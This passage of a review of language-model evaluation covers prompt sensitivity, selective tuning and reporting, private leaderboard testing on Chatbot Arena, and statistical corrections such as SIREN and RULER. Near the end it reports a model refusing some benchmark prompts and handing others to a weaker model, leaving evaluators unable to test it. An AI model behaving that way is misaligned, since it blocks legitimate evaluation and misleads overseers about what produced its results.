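Bjarnason and colleagues review work from 2024 and earlier showing that spacing, punctuation and the order of examples in a prompt can shift scores. Newer results vary with what the researchers reworded. *KairosAgent* (2026) paraphrased the instructions that tell a forecasting agent how to use its tools, and accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points across three kinds of data, in no consistent direction. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) paraphrased the questions in ARC, a school science test, and accuracy fell by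 6 to 10 points for both Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Automatic prompt search changes scores more than light rewording does. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for better prompts for eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On its mathematics questions, the small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.9% with the default prompt and averaged about 30% with the prompts that the longest search kept. Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with the default prompt and averaged 16.1% with the prompts from the shortest search. Both averages come from fixed tables of scores and do not measure how much results vary between searches.

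Prompts and runs also interact. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 1,001 law questions under each of five prompts. In 11.6% of the question-prompt pairs, some of the ten answers were right and others were wrong.

### Questionable research practices

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 practices that can make a result misleading or impossible to check, nearly all of them short of fraud. Many concern contamination, in which test material leaks into a model's training or prompt. Several of the others describe the steps in the AIME example:

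- Prompt hacking: the evaluator picks the best prompting strategy after seeing the scores. Prompting can add about 10 points on hard tasks.
- Runtime hacking: the evaluator does the same with sampling settings or with the method of producing answers.
- Harness hacking: the evaluator picks the evaluation software that favours the model. Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on the exam benchmark MMLU in one program than in two others, because of subtle differences in how they formatted the prompt.
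- Golden seed: researchers train or tune with many random seeds and keep the best. Choosing among 10,000 seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, an image-recognition test.
- Point scores: the authors report a single run without an error bar, although ten runs on GPQA can differ by as much as 10 points.

A researcher can also leave a competitor's configuration untuned, which Leech and colleagues call nerfing. When Google launched Gemini, it compared the model with GPT-4 Turbo on a set of school mathematics problems. Gemini's score was based on a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4 Turbo's came from a prompt containing five worked examples. Even if both scores are accurate, part of the gap between them comes from the difference in method.

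Leech and colleagues think prompt hacking can plausibly happen by accident, but not runtime hacking, harness hacking or golden seeds. That distinction seems too sharp, because someone who adjusts the temperature until the score stops rising may regard this as ordinary engineering. Their list gives examples of what can go wrong but doesn't estimate how common each practice is.

### How often papers report uncertainty

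*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) provides the best baseline for how often authors report uncertainty. De Wynter reviewed more than 2,000 works released between 2020 and mid-2024 and found that 57% claimed state-of-the-art results, meaning better than any earlier system. Only about a quarter of the papers making that claim backed it with a statistical test, a lower share than among the other papers. The share with tests fell between 2023 and 2024.

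GPT-4o classified the papers, and de Wynter checked 100 of them by hand for each criterion, finding an average accuracy of 92%. The papers came from the most cited works that refer to the GPT-3 paper or the GPT-4 report, so the sample favours frequently cited work. A statistical test differs from an error bar, and neither corrects for configurations that authors tried but did not report.

State-of-the-art claims remain common. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the evidence behind such claims, found them in the abstracts of often more than 30% of papers at major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Oh did not count how many of these papers gave error bars, but tested how well leaderboards support the claim that one model is better than another. Using ten public leaderboards, Oh compared pairs of leading models and called a comparison fragile if the model with the higher average met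 any of three conditions:

- Its lead was no more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between the two models across tasks.
- It won on no more than 60% of the tasks.
- Removing 20% of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order.

By this definition, 39% to 75% of comparisons were fragile. The two leaderboards for general language models, MMLU (39%) and LiveBench (44%), were among the least fragile. The definition is easy to meet, since a comparison only has to fail one of three conditions, and a model can be better on average while losing on many tasks. But on MMLU, comparisons among the top ten models were the most fragile, and the top two models were 0.07 points apart. Choosing a prompt after seeing the scores could easily reverse a gap that small.

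### SIREN: scoring the whole search

Reporting every configuration would show how much the evaluator searched, but it would not by itself give a fair score for the one that won. Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN (selection-aware inference for repeated-split evaluation) to estimate how well a search procedure performs. They define the broader target as

θ(B) = E[ μ(W, â(B; D)) ]

D is the set of development items on which the search compares configurations, and B is the search budget. The search returns the configuration â(B; D), and μ is that configuration's average score on a new item W. The expectation averages over different development sets, the randomness of the search and new items. So θ(B) is the expected score if someone repeated the whole search and used the resulting configuration on new items.

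SIREN approaches this target in five steps:

1. When the search ends, the evaluator freezes the shortlist of K configurations it has kept.
2. The evaluator takes a separate pool of items, which the search has not used, and splits it at random into a selecting half and a scoring half.
3. Each configuration k gets a score sₖ on the selecting half, which determines its weight qₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ). (Here τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and has nothing to do with heterogeneity.)
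4. The evaluator applies these weights to the configurations' scores on the scoring half and adds up the results.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, the evaluator averages the results.

Within each split, the configuration is selected on one half of the items and scored on the other, so good luck on the first half doesn't raise its score on the second.

The interval around the estimate comes from a bootstrap, a simulation of how the result would vary with other items. An item can affect the estimate directly, through the scoring half, or indirectly, by changing the weights in the selecting half. SIREN calculates each item's total contribution ψᵢ from both effects, and then computes

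G = (1/√M) Σ ζᵢ (ψᵢ − ψ̄)

where M is the number of items, ψ̄ is the average contribution and each ζᵢ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Repeating the draw 2,000 times shows how much the estimate is likely to vary, without another search. An item keeps the same ζᵢ for every model and budget, so comparisons take into account that all the models faced the same items.

Zhang and colleagues checked the intervals in a simulation where all configurations had the same true quality and were tested on 500 items. With one configuration, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 95.7% of the time. When the best of 50 configurations was chosen, its score was 4.3 points too high on average, and the interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. The intervals were more than wide enough for the spread of winning scores, but every interval that missed was above the true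 value. SIREN's intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

On MMLU-Pro, the team tested eleven open models at four budgets with two search methods, random search and the prompt-optimising program DSPy. That makes 44 cases for each combination of subject and method. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from a reference value, and how often they were right about whether the tuned system beat the default prompt.

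| Subject and search method | Winner's score minus reference (points) | SIREN minus reference (points) | Correct verdicts, winner | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

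These results are biased in SIREN's favor, because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule. With τ set to 1 and scores measured from 0 to 1, the weights are nearly equal. For example, two prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, but most users would deploy only the best prompt. Much of the apparent inflation in the winner's score is just the difference between a good prompt and an average one.

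Zhang and colleagues addressed this by comparing each method with a target based on its own selection rule. The average error was then 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the correct verdict in 165 of 176 cases. But this comparison may understate the error in the winner's score. The simulation drew its fresh items from the same score table, and the analysis treated the averages in that table as true, so it could not detect luck already present in them. The MMLU-Pro results show that the choice of reporting rule can change a verdict, but not how large the winner's curse was in these searches.

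SIREN's guarantees apply only to the shortlist from one completed search, so they don't show that it reaches the broader target θ(B). To compare the two, the team ran ten searches with Qwen3-8B on law questions. The weighted shortlist from one search scored 34.7% on separate items, and the prompts that all ten searches returned averaged 35.2%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, too wide to show that the two agree to within a point.

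SIREN also cannot correct for a search that nobody recorded. An evaluator may have discarded twenty prompts by hand, switched scoring rules or abandoned a whole search method before freezing the shortlist. If those trials used the evaluation pool, its items are no longer fresh, and SIREN cannot detect this. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. A reader who has only the published score cannot apply the correction, because it requires item-by-item results for every configuration on the shortlist.

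## Private trial versions and the top of a leaderboard

Developers also choose among versions of the model itself. Late in development, a company often has a dozen or more trial versions with slightly different training data or settings, and must decide which one to release. If it tests all of them on a public leaderboard but only the released version's score appears there, readers see the highest score and not the lower ones.

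The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares language models. LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, started it in May 2023. The organisation that runs it later took the name LMArena and is now called Arena.

### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The leaderboard therefore has no fixed set of prompts, and visitors' votes take the place of an answer key.

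A model's share of wins would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. Arena allows for this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also rates players in sports and online games. It gives every language model i a strength βᵢ, and the probability that a visitor prefers i to j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale like the one chess players use:

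Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51.4%. When opponents are evenly matched, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. After 3,000 votes, it is 6.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±12 points.

The Bradley–Terry method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's results. A developer breaks that assumption by testing several private versions and publishing only the one with the highest score. The leaderboard leaves out the votes on the other versions, and the calculation doesn't correct for the selection, so the winner's curse inflates the published score.

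### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how often this happens. They assembled records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the team also ran a script that took part in 5,864 comparisons on the site between January and March 2025. The script asked each anonymous model what it was and who had trained it. The team used answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta" to link codenames to developers.

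*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on Arena's main leaderboard. Meta's 27 appeared shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. According to the paper's conference abstract, a developer tested 27 private versions before publishing one model, which took second place.

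The count of 27 is approximate. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, and some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The evidence for seven of the 27 Meta codenames is only one to four answers each. Llama 4 also included more than one model, so the 27 were not necessarily competing for a single place. But the script could also have missed versions that appeared only briefly. Arena did not dispute the figure in its point-by-point reply to the paper.

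Testing before release was common, though rarely on this scale. LMArena's *two year celebration* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, or less than one private test per public model. Indirect evidence also suggests that developers tested versions in parallel. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model regained the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google developed the second model from scratch within that week.

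Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

Singh and colleagues describe the private tests as an "unstated policy" that favours a few large companies. Arena replies that its rules for unreleased models have been public since March 1, 2024 (LMSYS, 2024), and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. It adds that it helped Cohere test nine models before release in early 2025, more than it helped OpenAI or xAI test.

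Arena had a public policy on unreleased models, but in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording did not make this clear. We cannot tell from the counts whether Arena favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, but Arena may have turned these laboratories away, or the laboratories may not have known they could ask, or may have had no extra versions to test.

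### How much private testing raises a score

The paper's second version, from May 2025, gives two estimates of the gain from private testing. In a summary box, testing 10 model versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text and appendix, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The larger figure is probably left over from the original version, because Arena criticised a claim of "100+ points" in its reply and the text now describes a simulation that yields 50.

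Arena correctly objected that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance, so the size of the gain depends on that choice and not on the leaderboard. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their trial versions differ. The best of 10 normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of 65 points between versions. The best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of about 27.

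If the versions are equally good, no such assumption is needed, because the number of votes determines the noise. The table combines the standard error, 347/√n, with the formula for the best of k independent attempts.

| Equally good versions tested | Inflation after 1,000 votes each (points) | After 3,000 votes each | After 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
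| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Arena estimates the inflation for 50 tests and 3,000 votes at about 11 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case because they use the approximation √(2 ln k), which overstates the expected maximum. The two sides therefore largely agree on the effect of luck alone. Inflation of 11 to 14 points would raise a model's expected share of wins against an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%, but it can move the model up several places where scores are close.

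Their larger disagreement is over versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues argue that selection bias then persists however many votes each version receives, but this is true only if the released version is compared with the developer's average version. If 20 versions have a standard deviation of 27 points and 3,000 votes each, luck contributes about 3 of the 50 points gained by releasing the top scorer. The other 47 reflect visitors' real preference for that version over the average one. Arena makes this point when it says that helping developers find their best model "is a good thing."

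A better Arena score does not always mean a better model in other uses. In April 2025, Arena stated that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes this statement in his commentary on the paper and calls it a "pseudo-apology". The public could download a different version, which Arena then added to the leaderboard separately. Even an accurate score for the customised version could have misled anyone who used the public one, so choosing the best of several scores was not the main fault here.

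Private testing may also help a developer tailor its models to the leaderboard, because each version collects more of the visitors' prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the proportion of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that uses prompts from the site, but had little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with leaderboard scores. But that correlation comes from models in general, and it could be weaker for a model trained on the same kind of prompt. The experiment makes it plausible that access to the data gives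 an advantage, but it does not show how large the advantage is on the leaderboard itself.

### Two identical models, two scores

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect directly in March 2025 by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 (+19/−23) and the other 1052 (+21/−22), with four other models ranked between them.

Arena answers that the intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. It also complains that the original paper left the intervals out, although the May version includes them. Arena is right about the scoring, since the standard error of the difference is about 15 points and two identical models would differ by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. But the paper's argument depends only on ordinary noise. A developer who submits two identical copies with intervals this wide and keeps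 the higher score gains about 6 points on average without improving the model.

They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had performed about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Noise alone would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so visitors probably did prefer one version to the other.

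### Fresh votes and Arena's current policy

Arena's strongest argument is that the inflation fades as a released model collects new votes, which had no influence on which version the developer chose. If a score combines n₀ votes from before the choice with n₁ votes from after it, the inflation shrinks to roughly n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of its original size. With 50 equally good versions and 3,000 votes each, 14 points of inflation fall to 9 after 2,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000. The score is therefore least trustworthy just after launch, when a new model attracts the most attention.

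In its reply, Arena promised to mark some of these early scores. Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena labelled a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops the ten-version condition, so every model that visitors tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes.

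Arena's rules of April 2026 also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, or if the model is not public within two weeks of the score's release, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it is evaluated again.

Developers may still submit several versions for private testing, as far as Arena's capacity allows, and receive the results privately once each version has at least 1,000 votes. According to Arena's FAQ, a codenamed model is added to the public leaderboard if it meets the company's own release criteria and the policy's requirements. Singh and colleagues had recommended permanently publishing the scores of all submitted versions and limiting each developer to a fixed number, for example three at a time. Under the current rules, the public can see that a score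 is preliminary but not how many other versions the model beat.

### How many hidden versions a lead can withstand

Nobody can calculate the right correction without knowing how many hidden versions a developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many a developer could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being convincing evidence. Rosenthal took a similar approach to unpublished studies.

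The calculation starts from the hypothesis that none of the developer's k versions is truly better than the rival. The largest misleading lead is most likely if every version is exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen assume this worst case. They put all scores on a scale where the noise in each has a variance of 1. The noise in a version's lead then has two parts. One part, G, is common to all the versions, because they resemble one another and because the rival's own luck affects every comparison. The other part belongs to a single version. The probability that the best version leads by more than m is

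P(lead > m) = E[ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w) )^k ]

Here ρ_w is the correlation between the scores of two versions, and ρ_b is the correlation between a version's score and the rival's. G is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. For a given G, the Φ term is the probability that one version's lead stays below m, and raising it to the power k gives the probability that all k leads stay below m. E denotes the average over G.

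A lead passes the test if this probability is 5% or less. Repeating the calculation for different values of ρ_w gives a curve of the largest k at which the lead still passes. This k is larger when the versions are more alike, because more of the luck in their scores is shared. ρ_w must be the minimum over all pairs of versions, not the average, because even one unusual version among many near-copies gives the developer an extra chance.

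Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average accuracy on several benchmarks. In its first edition, the top model's lead was 2.61 times its standard error, above the uncorrected significance threshold of 1.64. The lead remains significant with 13 hidden versions if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.42, and with 17 if the minimum is 0.56. With 27, the number of Meta codenames on Chatbot Arena, the minimum must be 0.69. These figures treat the lead's standard error and the top model's correlation with its rival as known, but selection can distort those estimates too. When the analysis allows for this, the lead remains significant with only 8 versions at a correlation of 0.56, and 27 versions require a correlation of 0.85.

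The answer depends heavily on how alike a company's trial versions are, and the correlation between their scores is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen trained five versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 items, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. When they pooled all the items, the correlation between two versions was typically 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, whatever its size, and the correlation between scores calculated that way was only 0.46.

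The difference arises because the sampling variance of a benchmark's average is proportional to 1/n. GSM8K has fewer than a tenth of the items but contributes 91% of the variance in the combined score. The versions had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these by their shares of the variance gives

0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94 ≈ 0.45

which is close to the measured value. Pooling the items instead gives MMLU most of the weight. The mistake matters because the inflation of a winning score is proportional to √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.90, picking the best version inflates the score by 32% as much as it would with independent versions, and at 0.46 by 73%.

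The correlation of 0.46 for these five models depends on assuming that a repeat of the test would draw new items one at a time. MMLU groups its items into 57 subjects. If a repeat would draw whole subjects instead, MMLU contributes more of the variance and the correlation rises to 0.92. The evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of variability between items the score should account for before choosing a correlation.

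Measurements of other model families do not narrow the range much. Across 12 families on the leaderboard, the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.565. In three sets of 20 versions that the authors trained, the lowest correlations were between 0.42 and 0.45. Ten versions that they trained by a method that changes a model very little had a typical correlation of 0.81. A company's hidden versions could fall anywhere in this range.

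### Most small leads are within the noise

Hidden versions mattered for few of the leads that Yang and Chen examined. They tested 394 comparisons between models in adjacent places on the leaderboard's first edition. In 391, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even without a correction for hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Only one of the other three leads remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 27 hidden versions. This conservative correction makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of versions and assumes nothing about how similar they are.

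The number is less damning than it sounds, because with nearly 400 models on one list, most adjacent models are bound to have close scores, and few readers care whether a model is 200th or 201st. A lead that fails the test may also be real but too small for the benchmark to detect. Some leads do hold up. On the second edition, the fourth-placed model's lead was 3.01 standard errors and withstood 27 hidden versions under every adjustment in the main analysis.

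The method has limits that its users cannot check from public data. It assumes that the developer fixed its set of versions before seeing any results. If the developer used each score to design the next version, the guarantee no longer applies. A lead that passes shows that at least one of the developer's versions is better than the rival, but that version may not be the published one. The curve does not estimate how many versions anyone tested. The figure of 27 comes from a different leaderboard, and there is no evidence that developers on this one did the same.

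### Correcting scores for rank

The winner's curse affects a leaderboard even if every developer submits a single version. *SOTA or Luck?* presents a method called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report) that estimates this effect from the item-by-item results of all the entries:

1. Draw m items at random from the benchmark's N, allowing repeats. The paper uses m = N^0.9, which is 268 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified.
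2. Score every entry on the drawn items and rank them again.
3. For each place in the new ranking, subtract the entry's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences for each place, and multiply by √(m/N), because a full-sized benchmark has less noise than the smaller draws.
5. Subtract the result from the published score of the entry in that place.

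An ordinary bootstrap would draw N items each time. This works badly for rankings because it treats small gaps between the published scores as real, when they may be due to luck. Drawing fewer items adds enough noise to reorder entries whose scores are too close to distinguish, while entries separated by large gaps stay in order.

The same draws show how uncertain each rank is. RULER records how often an entry finishes in each place and reports the range of places that contains at least 80% of those finishes. It then works down the leaderboard and puts entries in the same tier as long as all their ranges share at least one place.

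In February 2026, SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, each a combination of a model and agent software. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, which RULER lowers to 78.3%. These two finished first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry finished first in 26.4%. The leading tier contained 13 entries.

An adjustment of 0.9 points is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's top score during 2025, which had a median of 0.8 points. An increase of this size is therefore weak evidence of progress. The adjustment does not show that those seven records were false, because it is an estimate for the leaders of 2026.

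The paper applied RULER to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 items) to 3.86 on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 items). The leading tier contained more than one entry on 12 of the 14 benchmarks, but its size depends on the chosen range. Widening the range from 80% to the more usual 95% expands the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified from 13 entries to 24.

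Two checks suggest that the score adjustment works on average. In the first, the team randomly split each benchmark's items in half 200 times, ranked the entries on one half and scored them on the other. The winner's score on the ranking half was too high by an average of 2.38 points, and RULER reduced the average error to 0.73. Inflation is larger here than on a full benchmark because each half has fewer items. In the second, the team simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The adjustment reduced the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21.

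RULER removes most of the tendency to overstate the winner's score, but it cannot show how lucky a particular winner was. In the simulation, the root-mean-square error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. RULER may also correct too much when entries differ by about as much as the noise.

RULER's theory assumes that the items are independent draws from one population. But the items in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and an agent that handles one problem in a project well may do well on others in it. To check whether this mattered, the team tried drawing items separately within each project, and also drawing whole projects. The adjustment was 1.20 points with the first method and 1.16 with the second, compared with 1.12 for ordinary draws in the same check (which differs from the 0.9 in the main analysis). Dependence between items made little difference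 here, although the telecommunications part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, was more sensitive to it.

### Hidden versions and visible entries

RULER cannot correct for private testing, because the losing versions are not among the entries it ranks. If a leaderboard has 500 items and a single entry, which scores about 79%, RULER makes no adjustment because there is nothing to rank. But if the developer picked that entry as the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions whose scores had a correlation of 0.56, its score would be nearly 2 points too high on average. If 173 developers instead each build one version and submit it, the leader's score is still too high even though nobody has hidden anything, because its place at the top partly reflects luck.

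Leaderboards can have both errors, and correcting for visible noise does not remove the hidden selection. Anyone with the item-by-item results of the public entries can estimate the visible error. For the hidden error, Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many versions they considered and to provide a record of how they fixed that set before seeing any results. Fresh items or votes reduce both errors if they come after the developer has chosen its version and do not count towards the ranking that put that version first.

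## Which benchmarks and which models are reported

Every model on a leaderboard is scored on the same test, but in a launch announcement the developer chooses which benchmarks to include and which rival models to show beside its own. If all published scores were put in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, most cells would be empty.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiled a table of benchmark scores in May 2026 from launch posts, technical reports, model pages and public leaderboards. The table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) contained a score. Merging near-duplicates and dropping the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Most of these scores are for well-known models on popular benchmarks. Even developers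 that report many scores omit most of the benchmarks. The launch reports for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, each cover about 40.

The gaps matter less because the published scores are largely enough to work out the missing ones. Two numbers per model explain more than 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they share. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the published scores, their method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. But that test used only scores that somebody had chosen to publish. A developer has the strongest motive to leave out a benchmark when its model does worse on it than expected from its other results, and a prediction of that missing score would be too high.

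### Why a cell is empty

Very good models can also lack scores on a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared Indian models with four leading foreign models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. As of August 2026, the developers of those four reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. Both benchmarks are saturated, meaning strong models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate them.

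Averaging the available scores can therefore reverse a ranking. Agarwal and Jain's table of general benchmarks gives five scores for Sarvam-105B, which average 72%, and three for Claude Opus 5, which average 62%. Yet Claude Opus 5 scores higher on the two benchmarks with results for both models, by 10 points on MMLU-Pro and by 54 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Claude Opus 5's average is lower because it includes harder tests and leaves out the easy ones.

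Saturation is one of several reasons for a gap, and each has different implications for the missing score.

| Reason for the empty cell | Likely value of the missing score | Can recorded facts account for the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer got a poor result and withheld it | Low | No, the score is missing not at random |
| The benchmark is saturated | High | Mostly, because other models' scores show the saturation |
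| Running the benchmark costs too much | Could be high or low | Partly, if the cost is public |
| The benchmark is newer than the model | Often low, because new benchmarks tend to be harder | Yes, because both dates are public |
| The model's safeguards block the test | Unknown | Partly, if the evaluator reports the refusals |
| The model does not do that kind of task | There is none | Yes |

Cost has become a serious obstacle to testing models. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of testing leading models grows 3- to 18-fold a year. One project spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine agent benchmarks, and testing GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. Whether a result is missing because of cost may still depend indirectly on the score, because models that reason at greater length cost more to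 test and often do better.

Safeguards prevented outside evaluators from fully testing Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused some test prompts and passed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score reflects both models, so an evaluator may reasonably leave it out of a results table.

When a score was missing, Agarwal and Jain could not tell whether the developer had skipped the benchmark or had run it and withheld the result. In their comparison, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding agents, but Anthropic published no score for it on three other coding benchmarks. A reader who looked only at those three might conclude that the model was weak at coding.

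Choosing tests after seeing the results can also make a useless method look good. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), using their own collection of 85 data sets of sequential measurements. They compared a standard way of classifying the sequences with a version that discarded the first quarter of each one. The truncated version made fewer errors on all 20 data sets that they chose to favor it. Across the full collection, it reduced the error rate by at least one point on only 19 data sets, and its losses were generally larger than its gains.

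### The Rosetta Stone test

If developers report the benchmarks that suit their models, or train models towards the benchmarks they plan to report, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, carried out the best direct test of this. They fitted one equation to scores from many benchmarks:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

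C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On the capability scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year.

The test proceeds as follows:

1. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight major developers had ever published its own model's score on it.
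2. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that covered the most models.
3. They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups. Separate estimates have no common zero point, so they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor.
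4. They averaged the difference in capability over all models, repeated the analysis with other anchors, and averaged again.
5. For each anchor, they divided the remaining benchmarks into two groups at random 100 times, to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. This is a permutation test.

Models were 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this gap as a sixth of a year's progress, which matches the faster pace they found after April 2024, 0.69 units a year. At 0.55 units a year, the gap would equal slightly more than a fifth of a year's progress. For comparison, their estimates for o3 and GPT-5 differ by 0.14.

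The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random groupings produced a gap this large about one time in five. The test therefore gave no significant evidence of selective reporting or of training towards particular benchmarks.

With only 19 benchmarks, however, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the random gaps are roughly normal, an average p of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10 units if the test was two-sided, or 0.16 if it was one-sided. The upper end of a 95% interval would then be between 0.3 and 0.4 units. The results make an advantage of a full year's progress unlikely, but they are compatible with no advantage and with an advantage of seven to nine months.

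The design also cannot detect some kinds of selection, however many benchmarks it includes. It counts a benchmark as reported if even one developer published a score on it, so it would miss another developer who ran the benchmark, did badly and withheld the result. It would also miss an advantage that all models share equally, because raising every model's score on a benchmark has the same effect in the equation as lowering the benchmark's difficulty, D_b.

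A significant gap would have been hard to interpret too. The reported benchmarks lean towards coding, mathematics and computer use, while the unreported ones from the same period include story writing, games and recognising places in photographs. Developers may work harder on coding because customers pay for it, and models would then do better on the reported group without any selective reporting. (Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study.)

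### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Independent reruns test only whether the scores that developers reported are accurate. In the GPQA Diamond comparison where Epoch AI found no significant gaps, seven of the eight developers had published their own scores, and six of these were higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the seven published scores were 1.1 points higher, with a rough 95% interval from −0.9 to +3.1. This is consistent with a small upward bias on this benchmark, but not a large one.

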